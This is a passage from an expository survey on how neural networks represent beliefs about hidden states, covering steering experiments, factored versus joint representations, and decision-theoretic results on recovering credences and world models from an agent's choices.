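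In both cases, a linear map from the activations recovered the compact vectors. Riechers and colleagues found that the angles between pairs of decoded vectors matched the correct angles with an R² of at least 0.99. When they instead fitted the activations to belief states from a classical approximation that uses only the last three tokens, the R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Transformers and three types of recurrent network all learned much the same geometry, and untrained networks fitted it poorly.

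Comparing the network with only one classical alternative is a weak test. For sequences of limited length, a hidden Markov model with one latent state for every history would match either process perfectly. But it would need an enormous number of states, and the readout recovers a point in two or three dimensions, with no sign of a separate state for each history. This suggests that a network can hold everything the past reveals about the future without having credences over any finite set of latent states. Riechers and colleagues add that a predictive vector always determines a probability for every future sequence of tokens. The network can therefore still be described as having credences over possible worlds if each world is a complete future sequence. That description is harder to justify if the worlds are supposed to be hidden facts that explain the tokens.

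### Changing the belief and watching the output

Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether their network uses the beliefs that the readout recovers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the original Mess3 network. They changed the activations along the readout's directions to move the decoded belief to a chosen target, then checked whether the network's next-token probabilities changed to match.

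With ordinary regression, the method of the original study, they hardly moved at all. This readout was the most accurate one available, and changing what it reads had almost no effect on the network's output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between activity in that direction and the belief, σ² is the variance of the activity, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. A direction in which the activations barely vary can then get a huge weight, even if its connection with the belief is slight. If its covariance is a thousandth of another direction's and its variance a millionth, its weight is a thousand times larger. In the Mess3 network, one direction with practically no variance held over 90%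 of the readout's squared weight.

Ridge regression sets λ above zero, which stops such weights from growing. The results for the two readouts were:

| Readout of the Mess3 beliefs | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| ridge regression (λ = 0.1) | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Measured by mean squared error, the ridge readout decodes about forty times worse than the ordinary one and steers about a hundred times better. Emneby and colleagues also searched directly for the directions that best control the output, regardless of what they decode. These were close to the ridge directions and nearly at right angles to the ordinary ones. Testing on held-out sequences wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the ordinary readout did better there too. So the network uses something very like the belief state, but the version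 it uses gives a visibly distorted triangle, and the near-perfect fractal overstates how cleanly the network represents its beliefs.

Even this success is limited evidence, for the same reason that Mess3 was a weak test before. The researchers intervened just before the output, on a process whose beliefs and next-token probabilities determine each other, so steering the belief there is the same as steering the next prediction.

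Other interventions give mixed results. Abdullah X replaced a network's activations with the average for one latent state and compared the output with the correct prediction for that state. When the tokens were informative about the state, this brought the output much closer to the correct prediction, while using the average for a wrong state did not. The effect disappeared when the tokens carried little information about the state. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on pairs of processes that influence each other and inserted the belief from a different history. In their main example, this closed about 98% of the gap between the old prediction and the one the new belief implies, and blends of the two beliefs produced intermediate predictions. They report that steering failed for some of the processes they tried.

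Balcells and colleagues applied the method to six open language models with up to nine billion parameters, without any further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, such as "F Q V F Q", and the language model's predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Across 40 processes, 30 of them new and so unlikely to be in the models' training data, linear readouts recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities could, so the models also encoded information about later tokens. Inserting a different belief at the last ten positions shifted the output towards the prediction that belief implies, but inserting random beliefs did not.

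Balcells and colleagues also tried changing a belief only in ways that leave the next-token prediction unchanged. The change was detectable in readouts from later layers, but they could not say whether it affected the model's predictions for later tokens. In the one-layer networks that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, it couldn't, because the finished belief forms after the only attention layer and so can't reach later positions. In a deeper network it might, which could be tested with the Zero-One-Random process by moving a network from the belief after "01" to the belief after "10". This keeps the next token at 50/50, so the test would be checking whether the probability that the token after that is a 0 falls from 1 towards 1/4.

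## Tracking parts of the world separately

Mess3 has three latent states whose probabilities sum to 1, so a belief about it takes two numbers. Five such processes running side by side have 3^5 = 243 combinations of states. An agent could track them with a joint representation, which is one probability distribution over all the combinations, or a factored one, which is a separate belief about each process. For N parts with d states each, the joint representation takes d^N − 1 numbers and the factored one takes N(d − 1). The five processes need 242 numbers jointly and 10 separately. For the robot's building with 300 yes-or-no facts, the figures are about 2 × 10^90 and 300.

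### Two lifts on one fuse

Suppose a building has two lifts on the same fuse, so either both run or neither does, and the probability that the fuse has blown is 1/2.

| | Both run | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint belief | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Separate beliefs, multiplied | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A robot that tracks the lifts separately stores a credence of 1/2 that each is running, and both numbers are correct. But it has no record that the lifts share a fuse, so it can only multiply the numbers, which gives 1/4 to every combination. If it then finds the first lift stopped, its credence that the second is running stays at 1/2 when it should drop to 0. Staying at 1/2 would be right in a building where each lift has its own fuse. The robot stores the same two numbers in both buildings, so no rule for updating them can be right in both.

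In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues measure what factoring loses by the total correlation. For two parts a and b it is

$$C = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For the two lifts, this quantity is one bit, which is the amount of information the state of one lift gives about the other. It is zero when the parts are independent.

Tracking parts of the world separately can fail even if they start out independent, because an observation can make them dependent. For example, a power cut or a door jam can stop a lift, and each has an independent prior probability of 0.2. Once the robot sees that the lift has stopped, the probability is 0.44 for a power cut alone, 0.44 for a jam alone, 0.11 for both and 0 for neither. If the robot kept separate beliefs about the two causes, it would give each a probability of 0.56. Combining these as if they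 were independent would give "neither" a probability of 0.20, although the robot has just ruled it out.

Factoring loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent given the token. In terms of the update tables T^(x) for hidden Markov models, the entry for each joint move must be a product of one entry per part:

$$T^{(x)}_{(i_1,\dots,i_N)\to(j_1,\dots,j_N)} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} T^{(x)}_{n,\;i_n\to j_n}$$

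If the agent's beliefs about the parts also start out independent, they stay independent after every token, and the agent can apply the ordinary update rule to each part separately. The stopped lift breaks this condition because it rules out one combination of causes without ruling out any single cause.

### Five processes in one token

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data that a network could track in either format. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, the process whose beliefs lie in a disc. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and a single token represented the combination. Mess3 has three symbols and the Bloch Walk has four, so there are 3^3 × 4^2 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the total to 433 tokens. The tokens were arbitrary labels that didn't show which symbols they had in common, so a network could discover the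 five processes only from the statistics of the sequences.

Linear readouts recovered the beliefs about all five processes. That alone doesn't show whether the network stores joint or separate probabilities, because the separate ones are sums of the joint ones and so can be read out linearly in both cases. But the joint probabilities can't always be computed linearly from the separate ones. If a network assigns credences p and q to two independent lifts running, the probability that both are running is pq, which is not a weighted sum of p and q. A network that stores joint probabilities along separate directions must therefore vary in more directions than one that stores p and q, even if the lifts are independent.

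The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to count how many directions account for 95% of the variance. Correct joint beliefs about the five processes would need 135 directions, and separate beliefs would need 10. An untrained network needed about 100. During training the number fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11.

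Networks with 480-dimensional residual streams also used the factored format, so lack of room probably doesn't explain the low count in the main networks, whose 120 dimensions were too few for the joint representation. The result also held for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of 8. Recurrent networks showed a weaker version. One with 32 units needed about 10 directions, and one with 64 units needed about 16.

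In a factored representation, each process should also have its own directions. To test this, Shai and colleagues varied one process's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and counted the directions along which the internal state varied. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together, so the processes shared few directions. The separation is already present in the table that turns each token into a vector. After training, this table had about 12 substantial dimensions, the number needed to encode the five symbols separately (two for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice).

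This is limited evidence about beliefs, because in these processes the belief about each part and the probabilities of its next symbol determine each other, as in the original Mess3 experiment. The network may have learned only to factor its next-token predictions.

### Connected parts and noisy tokens

Parts of the world can influence each other and still be conditionally independent, as long as the token reveals the influence. In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which each process's symbol determined which update table the next process used. An observer who sees the token knows every symbol and therefore which table applies to each process. Separate beliefs about the processes are still enough, even though their states are now correlated over the data as a whole. The trained network used 10 directions.

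The third experiment broke the condition by replacing the correct token with a random one with probability ε, without marking the replacement. This makes beliefs about the parts depend on each other. Suppose two hidden coins each land heads or tails, and a token gives both results, but half of all tokens are random. After the token for "heads, heads", the probability that both coins show heads is 5/8, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/8. Each coin therefore shows heads with probability 3/4. If the observer then learns that the first coin shows tails, the token must have been random, so the probability that the second shows heads falls to 1/2, whereas an observer with separate beliefs about each coin would leave it at 3/4.

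Shai and colleagues trained networks at noise levels ε from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations shrank to roughly the ten factored dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They mostly stayed there for ε up to 0.05, but at higher levels they later spread into more dimensions as the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. Even at ε = 0.5, the final pattern was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

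The researchers see this as support for their factored world hypothesis, which holds that transformers have a built-in tendency to represent the world as separate parts, even when a joint representation would be more accurate. It is less clear why the network learns the separate beliefs first. Separate beliefs probably account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction on this data, and correlations for the rest, so training by small steps might find the separate beliefs first even if neither format were easier to learn. A stricter test would use a process in which correlations help as much as separate beliefs do. Counting directions could also miss some correlations, because a network might store them in directions that vary little.

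### Agents that respond to each other

In a chain, influence runs one way. Ehrlich and colleagues extended the theory to agents in a loop, where each agent's output is the other's input. Here, an agent is a small random machine that takes in a symbol, emits a symbol and changes its internal state, with probabilities that depend on the input and the current state.

They prove that an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can keep separate beliefs about them, if those beliefs start out independent. The proof needs one adjustment. One agent's latest action is still on its way to the other, so the observer counts it as part of the first agent's state. If the agents have R and S states and the second has X possible actions, the two formats take

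$$\text{joint: } RSX - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } (R - 1) + (SX - 1)$$

In Ehrlich and colleagues' main example, R is 3 and S and X are both 2, so the figures are 11 and 5. They also prove that any pair of sequences could have come from two agents in a loop. The existence of such a description therefore gives no information about the world, and the description only saves anything if the agents are small.

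A larger test followed the game of telephone, with each agent passing its output to the next. For N agents, the factored format takes 8N dimensions and the joint format takes 9^N − 1, so five agents take 40 dimensions in the factored format and 59,048 in the joint one. Joint beliefs would need 19 directions to account for 95% of the variance with three agents, 52 with four and 124 with five. The trained networks needed far fewer, and in each case the number was within one of the factored prediction.

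The linear fits for two agents were almost perfect, but in one arrangement an untrained network already gave an R² of at least 0.83, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the fits. In the main example, an edit changed the belief about one agent and left the belief about the other alone. This closed about 98% of the gap to the prediction of an ideal observer who had changed only that belief. Such edits closed at least 96% of the gap in every loop built from two of the three types of agent.

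In loops with the third type, a two-state process in which one symbol marks every return to the starting state, the edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit moved the output further from the target, which Ehrlich and colleagues cannot explain. All the edits took place after the last layer, so they show that the network's next prediction depends on separate beliefs about the agents, but not that the network uses those beliefs to update later ones.

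The edits worked only when the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to activations and wrote the new belief along its directions. Reversing the usual readout was less reliable because that readout sometimes relied on directions with little effect on the output, as did the Mess3 readout that Emneby and colleagues tested.

The experiment most relevant to language hid one agent's symbols from the observer. This made correct beliefs more complicated, because the observer's guess about each agent then depended on its guess about the other. Someone who hears only one side of a phone call has the same problem, since they have to guess what the other person said. In a loop of two five-state agents, correct beliefs needed 8 directions when the observer saw both agents' symbols and 22 when it saw only one agent's.

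Trained networks followed the pattern loosely. On average, 16 directions accounted for 95% of the variance when the networks observed everything, and about 27 did when they observed half. The number rose in all ten comparisons, but it varied widely around these averages, and the difference disappeared when the threshold was 80% of the variance.

### A hidden variable planted in English

Text gives only partial information about the situation that produced it. A word rarely settles the topic, the writer's mood and the kind of document all at once, so separate beliefs about them are not guaranteed to be enough. We also can't calculate the correct beliefs about such things to compare with a language model's.

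*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding one known variable to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea generated the text with a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. At every token, he pushed the teacher's activations along one of eight directions, which he chose to be unrelated in meaning and nearly at right angles. The hidden variable was the direction in use. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the variable stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring directions, so it kept each value for about 20 tokens on average. The corpus contained 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. A student model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text from scratch, without access to the teacher or the variable.

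The correct belief is computable because Jerpelea rebuilt the teacher's memory of the text before every token. Earlier pushes could therefore affect the next token only through the words already on the page. An ideal observer who knows the ring and the teacher's probabilities under each push would update like this:

$$b_t(j) \;\propto\; \sum_{i} b_{t-1}(i)\;T_{ij}\;P_j(x_t \mid \text{text so far})$$

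Here b_t(j) is the credence that direction j is active at token t, T_ij is the probability of moving from i to j, and P_j is the probability that the teacher under push j writes the token x_t. Each token carries little evidence, between 0.05 and 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the observer has to accumulate it across tokens. Even this observer's best guess is right only 76% of the time.

Jerpelea also trained two control students. The first was trained on text that the teacher wrote without any pushes. The second was trained on text with the same eight pushes and the same average stay in each state, but the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability. Recognising the states was as useful to this second student as to the main one, but its text had no ring to learn.

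| Student trained on | Best R² for the ideal observer's belief | Most probable state is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| pushes in ring order | 0.49 | 58% |
| pushes in random order | 0.41 | 52% |
| no pushes | low | above chance |

A linear readout thus recovers about half the variation in the correct belief from a network that learned it along with the rest of English. Most of this success doesn't depend on the ring, since the student that never saw the ring does nearly as well on the same documents. After enough tokens in one state, the text alone is sufficient to identify that state. Only the difference between 0.49 and 0.41 reflects how the variable moves. Jerpelea checked this explanation on the opening stretch of each document, before the variable first moved, where knowledge of the ring should hardly matter. The two students were indistinguishable there.

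The ring had a clearer effect on how the student represents the eight states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each state, again using only opening stretches so that traces of the previous state couldn't make neighbouring states look more similar. He then looked for a plane in which the eight averages lie on a circle. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight points on a circle, the true order fitted best. For both control students, it ranked somewhere in the middle. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, so it is one part of how the network arranges the states. The student seems to represent states as similar when one tends to follow the other, even though the directions behind them are unrelated in meaning.

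These results are correlational, since Jerpelea didn't alter the belief and check whether the student's output changed. They make it more plausible that networks track beliefs about hidden variables in realistic text. But the study planted only one such variable, so it doesn't show whether networks would track two separately.

### Searching a language model for triangles

Researchers studying an existing language model don't know in advance which variables to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family, for the shapes that beliefs would form. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, as in Mess3, and a belief over four states is a point in a tetrahedron.

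The search started from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. The autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features, of which about 68 are active at a typical token. Researchers use these features because single ones often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Jerpelea took his eight directions from a similar list. Levinson grouped features whose directions lie close to the same low-dimensional space. He then fitted a shape with corners to each group's activity and kept 13 groups, eleven with three corners and two with four. As a control, he also formed groups at random, and three of these passed the same geometric screening.

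Activations can form a triangle without representing a belief. Several features may each respond to a different region of some variable and together cover a triangle, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact. In that case, a point's position in the triangle adds no information beyond the most relevant single feature. If the position encodes a belief that mixes three states, it should predict the model's output better than any one feature. Levinson compared position with single features on the 50 next tokens whose probabilities varied most, once for points near a corner and once for points in the interior. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one comparison, and none of the random groups passed either.

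| What the corners seem to distinguish | Features | Tokens predicted better near corners | Tokens predicted better in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| content words, function words, specialist terms | 26 | 100% | 100% | not eligible |
| simple, formal and complex sentences | 22 | 100% | 58% | not eligible |
| function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | not eligible |
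| grammatical person and complexity | 10 | 0% | 84% | not eligible |
| third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |

The comparison somewhat favours the triangle, because a position in it has two free numbers and a single feature has only one. The random groups had the same advantage and still failed, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a group that pools several unrelated distinctions could also beat its best feature without encoding any belief, and Levinson acknowledges that his strongest group, which has 26 features, may be doing this.

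In the second test, which was causal, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed matched that corner's description. This test is only meaningful if the description fits unaltered text, which was true for eight of the 13 groups. Those eight scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored up to 0.36. The group for grammatical person scored highest and is the only one that passed both tests. Levinson didn't run the second test on the other four groups that passed the first, so its results aren't evidence against them.

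Even this group is a doubtful example of a belief. Its second-person corner rarely matched its description, although most of the corner examples lay near it, so only the line between the third-person and first-person corners is reliable. In the interior, position predicted the output worse than the best single feature did. A belief state would lie there when the model was uncertain, so its position would need to carry information. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are weaker evidence of belief states than Jerpelea's, which could at least be compared with a correct belief.

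Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five processes of the kind that Shai and colleagues used. The method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61, but plots of the activations showed several processes along the same directions. This suggests that a search for separate subspaces could miss beliefs that are there. It doesn't contradict the near-separation that Shai and colleagues found after the last layer, because the two networks differed in size and Levinson looked at an earlier layer.

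### What separate beliefs can and cannot do

Factoring saves computation as well as storage. To update a joint belief about five three-state processes directly, an agent multiplies 243 numbers by a table with 243 × 243 = 59,049 entries. Updating the processes separately uses five tables of nine entries, or 45 entries in total. A robot could update its beliefs about 300 changing facts with 1,200 multiplications if its observations kept the facts independent.

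A factored agent can also answer some questions about several parts at once. For example, its credence that one lift is running and the customer is at home is the product of two stored numbers. Other questions are hard to answer even though the belief takes little storage. A factored belief about the letters in Cooper's 3-SAT construction is exact, but the credence that every clause holds is still hard to compute.

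A factored agent's separate beliefs cannot represent any connection that would make news about one part of the world change the agent's credence about another. For example, they cannot represent "exactly one of the two lifts is running" or "if the first lift has stopped, the second probably has too". The obvious fix is to treat the two lifts as one part with four states, which takes three numbers instead of two. This works for a few connections, but treating twenty lifts as one part would take over a million numbers.

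Choosing different parts can let the agent store the same belief with fewer numbers. If the parts are "the first lift is running" and "the lifts are in the same state", the shared fuse gives the first a credence of 1/2 and the second a credence of 1, and multiplying them recovers the joint belief exactly. Whether a belief factors therefore depends on how the agent divides up the world. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which division a transformer will learn when several would fit the data. A division that works for most buildings may also fail in a particular one, such as a building with a notice in the entrance hall saying that both lifts share a fuse.

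After the first lift turned out to be stopped, a transformer's attention heads could attend to the notice again. A robot with a recurrent network that kept only a separate credence for each lift would cross the hall to try the second one. Checking its two credences beforehand would not have revealed this mistake, because 1/2 was correct for each lift.

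## Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

If a robot finds one lift stopped and crosses the hall to try a second lift on the same fuse, we can infer something about its beliefs without looking inside its network. Choices were the standard evidence for credences long before anyone could record activations. In the twentieth century, philosophers and statisticians worked out how much can be inferred about an agent's beliefs from its preferences, assuming those preferences are rational. Since 2025, researchers have proved related theorems about learned agents, which assume instead that the agent is good at its tasks.

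### Credences from preferences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure credences in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Measuring them is difficult because a choice depends on both how probable the agent thinks an outcome is and how much it wants that outcome, and both are unknown. Ramsey began by looking for a proposition with a credence of 1/2. The agent must not care about the proposition in itself, and it must be indifferent between a bet that gives the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and a bet that does the reverse. Bets on that proposition can then be used to measure utilities. If the delivery robot is indifferent between getting the locker for certain and an even chance of a delivery or a parcel sent back to the depot, the locker's utility is halfway between those of the other two outcomes.

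With the utilities known, Ramsey could measure any other credence. Suppose the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives y if a proposition q is true and z if it is false. Then

$$Cr(q) = \frac{U(x) - U(z)}{U(y) - U(z)}$$

In the dark hall, the robot would be indifferent between a guaranteed wasted trip (worth 2) and a gamble that gives a delivery (worth 10) if the lift is running and the depot (worth 0) if it isn't. Its credence that the lift is running is therefore 2/10 = 0.20, as in the table of worlds.

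Savage turned this idea into a theorem about preferences between acts. Apart from two technical conditions, his axioms are as follows:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some worlds, those worlds make no difference to the choice between them.
- The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever world it is in.
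- Which of two propositions the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the worlds into groups so improbable that changing the outcome in any one group wouldn't reverse the preference.

Savage proved that if an agent satisfies the axioms, there is exactly one probability distribution over worlds, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. (The last axiom requires infinitely many worlds. The robot has only eight, but adding the results of an endless series of coin tosses to each world would supply enough.) Results like Savage's are called representation theorems. Unlike Dutch book arguments, they don't involve the threat of losing money.

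In the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, the agent has preferences between propositions. The main axiom is that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" ranks somewhere between them. These preferences determine much less. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.5 that the lift is running, and values a running lift at 1 and a stopped one at −1. A second agent has a credence of 0.75 and utilities of 2/3 and −2. Take any proposition, and let q be the first agent's credence that the lift is running on the supposition that the proposition is true. The values that the two agents give to the proposition are

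$$V_1 = 2q - 1, \qquad V_2 = \frac{2q - 1}{q + 0.5}$$

Both values rise with q, so the agents rank all such propositions in the same order, although one gives even odds that the lift is running and the other gives odds of three to one. Bolker showed that the credences are unique only if the utilities have no upper or lower limit. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proposed a different remedy that starts from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable as well as its preferences.

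### Acting as if

Savage's distribution is unique only among representations that multiply probabilities by utilities and add up the results. In "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000), Lyle Zynda replaced every credence p with 9p + 1. The robot's credences of 0.20 and 0.80 become 2.8 and 8.2, which can't be probabilities because they add up to 11. But if the decision rule also changes, so that it subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before averaging, the agent makes all the same choices. Its preferences are therefore consistent with either set of credences.

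In Zynda's example, 0.20 and 2.8 seem to measure the same thing on two scales, like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a change of scale can't explain every case if utilities can vary from world to world. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the lift is running. It values every outcome 0.4 times as much as the robot does when the lift is running, and 1.6 times as much when the lift is stopped. In every world, its credence multiplied by its utility is the same as the robot's (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80), so it makes the same choices. No change of scale turns credences of 0.20 and 0.80 into 0.5 and 0.5. Savage's axioms don't exclude this agent, because it still ranks the outcomes in the same order in every world. His proof yields a single distribution only because it is restricted to utilities that are the same in every world.

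Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg reject representation theorems as a foundation for decision theory in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011). They argue that the theorems can't explain what credences are or show that a rational agent's credences must be probabilistic. One problem is that real people's preferences violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. Another is that the theorems relate preferences to numbers, not to states of mind. If "credence" only means a number that fits the agent's choices, saying that the robot used the locker because it had a low credence that the lift was running merely redescribes what it did.

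Patrick Maher had defended a weaker view in *Betting on Theories* (1993), on which an agent has the credences and utilities given by the interpretation that makes the best sense of its preferences. This view allows for agents that occasionally violate the axioms, and it favours probabilities over Zynda's numbers because probabilities give a simpler account. But an agent's credences then depend partly on what counts as making good sense of it, and two interpretations may do so equally well.

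According to *General agents contain world models*, a representation theorem does not show what an agent has learned about its real environment. Even a policy that picks actions at random may fit some set of beliefs and utilities. For example, an agent that values all outcomes equally has no reason to prefer one action over another. Savage's theorem also requires a complete ranking of acts, but we can observe only which action a trained network takes.

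### Assuming competence instead

*General agents contain world models* avoids assumptions about rationality by starting from how often the agent succeeds. The environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action.

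A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The paper assumes that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. δ is a form of regret, which measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

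The proof shows how to find P from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that whenever the robot presses the button at a lift door, the lift arrives with probability P. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the lift arrive at most k times in the next t presses, or it can turn right first and then have the lift arrive more than k times. It can't influence any press, so the only important decision is which way to turn. The number of arrivals X has a binomial distribution:

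$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{t}{r} P^{r} (1-P)^{t-r}$$

If P is 0.7 and there are ten presses, the chances are:

| k | At most k arrivals | More than k arrivals | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

We ask about each k in turn, starting from 0. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7. The proof's main estimate subtracts 1/2 from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. Any P between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten tries can't narrow P down further. An imperfect robot might switch elsewhere. With δ = 0.4, it could wait until k = 8, because at k = 7 the worse option's 0.38 chance is still more than 60% of the better option's 0.62, but it could not wait until k = 9.

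For goals of depth n, the general bound on the error of the estimate is

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each try takes two sub-goals (get to the door and press, then observe the right result) and the first move takes one more, so a depth of 101 allows 50 tries. At this depth, when P is 0.5, the bound is about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.14 for an agent with a δ of 0.75. So an agent that often fails must still have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long goals. For any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the error as small as we like.

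The bound is looser than necessary for an optimal agent, whose switch occurs exactly at the median number of arrivals. The median is within one of the average, so dividing it by the 50 tries gives an error of at most 0.02.

Rare events are much harder to recover. When P is 0.01, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than P. The chance that such an event doesn't happen in 50 tries is 0.61, so an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" straight away, as it would for any P below about 0.014, including 0. Getting the bound down to 0.001 for P = 0.01 would take goals with almost 20,000 sub-goals. If a lift door closed on the robot once in a hundred trips, the robot could pass all these tests without having learned that this ever happens.

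Agents that only pursue goals for the next step are an exception. The paper proves that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the target. If two buttons are equally likely to call the lift, always pressing the left one is optimal whether the lift comes 1% or 99% of the time. With longer goals, counting repeated successes provides a scale for measuring the probability, much as outcomes of known utility did for Ramsey.

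### A test on agents that had models

The researchers tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then had each agent choose between n successes in a row and k failures in a row. Where the agent's choice switches from one to the other, P^n is close to (1 − P)^k, which gives an estimate of P, the probability of success.

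| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them satisfied the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The estimates were still fairly accurate, and the error fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals on average, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for accurate estimates.

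However, each agent had an explicit model of the environment, built from its experience, and chose its actions by planning with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but not that a network trained without such a model acquires one. Planning with a learned model also explains why longer goals hardly helped for the agents with 500 steps of experience. With longer goals, these agents' choices revealed their models more exactly, but the models were wrong about the world.

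*General agents contain world models* describes a version of the theorem for an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, instead of in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model. This version is closer to Savage's theorem, and it requires less of the agent, which can plan imperfectly and doesn't need to rank every act. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

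### Uneven agents and random choices

Requiring the same maximum regret on every goal is unrealistic, because small weaknesses compound. An agent that performs one step 99% as well as possible has less than 1% of the best possible chance of achieving a goal that requires 500 successes in a row at that step. More generally, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that for any suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and any δ below 1, there is some goal on which the policy's regret exceeds δ.

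They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. Their questions ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in t tries and exactly r + 1. The first is at least as probable when

$$P \le \frac{r+1}{t+1}$$

so the agent's switching point places P in an interval of width 1/(t + 1). In the example with ten presses, an optimal robot first prefers the smaller number at r = 7, and the midpoint of the interval gives an estimate of 7.5/11 = 0.68. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

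$$\frac{1}{2(t+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With 50 tries and P = 0.5, this is about 0.01 for an optimal agent and 0.04 for one with δ = 0.1. So an agent can have an accurate model of how lifts behave and a poor model of everything else. Lu and colleagues also prove that for transitions that don't pass their test, any model consistent with the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment to some extent. However, their test needs the real value of P as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's choices match a known environment but can't establish what an agent has learned about an unknown one.

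Agents that choose at random need a separate argument, because a single choice no longer shows which option they favour. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". This works only if δ is below 1/2, because an agent that always tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing about P. Below that limit, P can still be estimated, but less precisely. With 50 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the guaranteed error is 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a deterministic agent.

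### Goals the agent can't see itself achieve

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state. This seems to be the result we need, since an agent only needs beliefs about states it can't see. But the bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which should make us suspicious.

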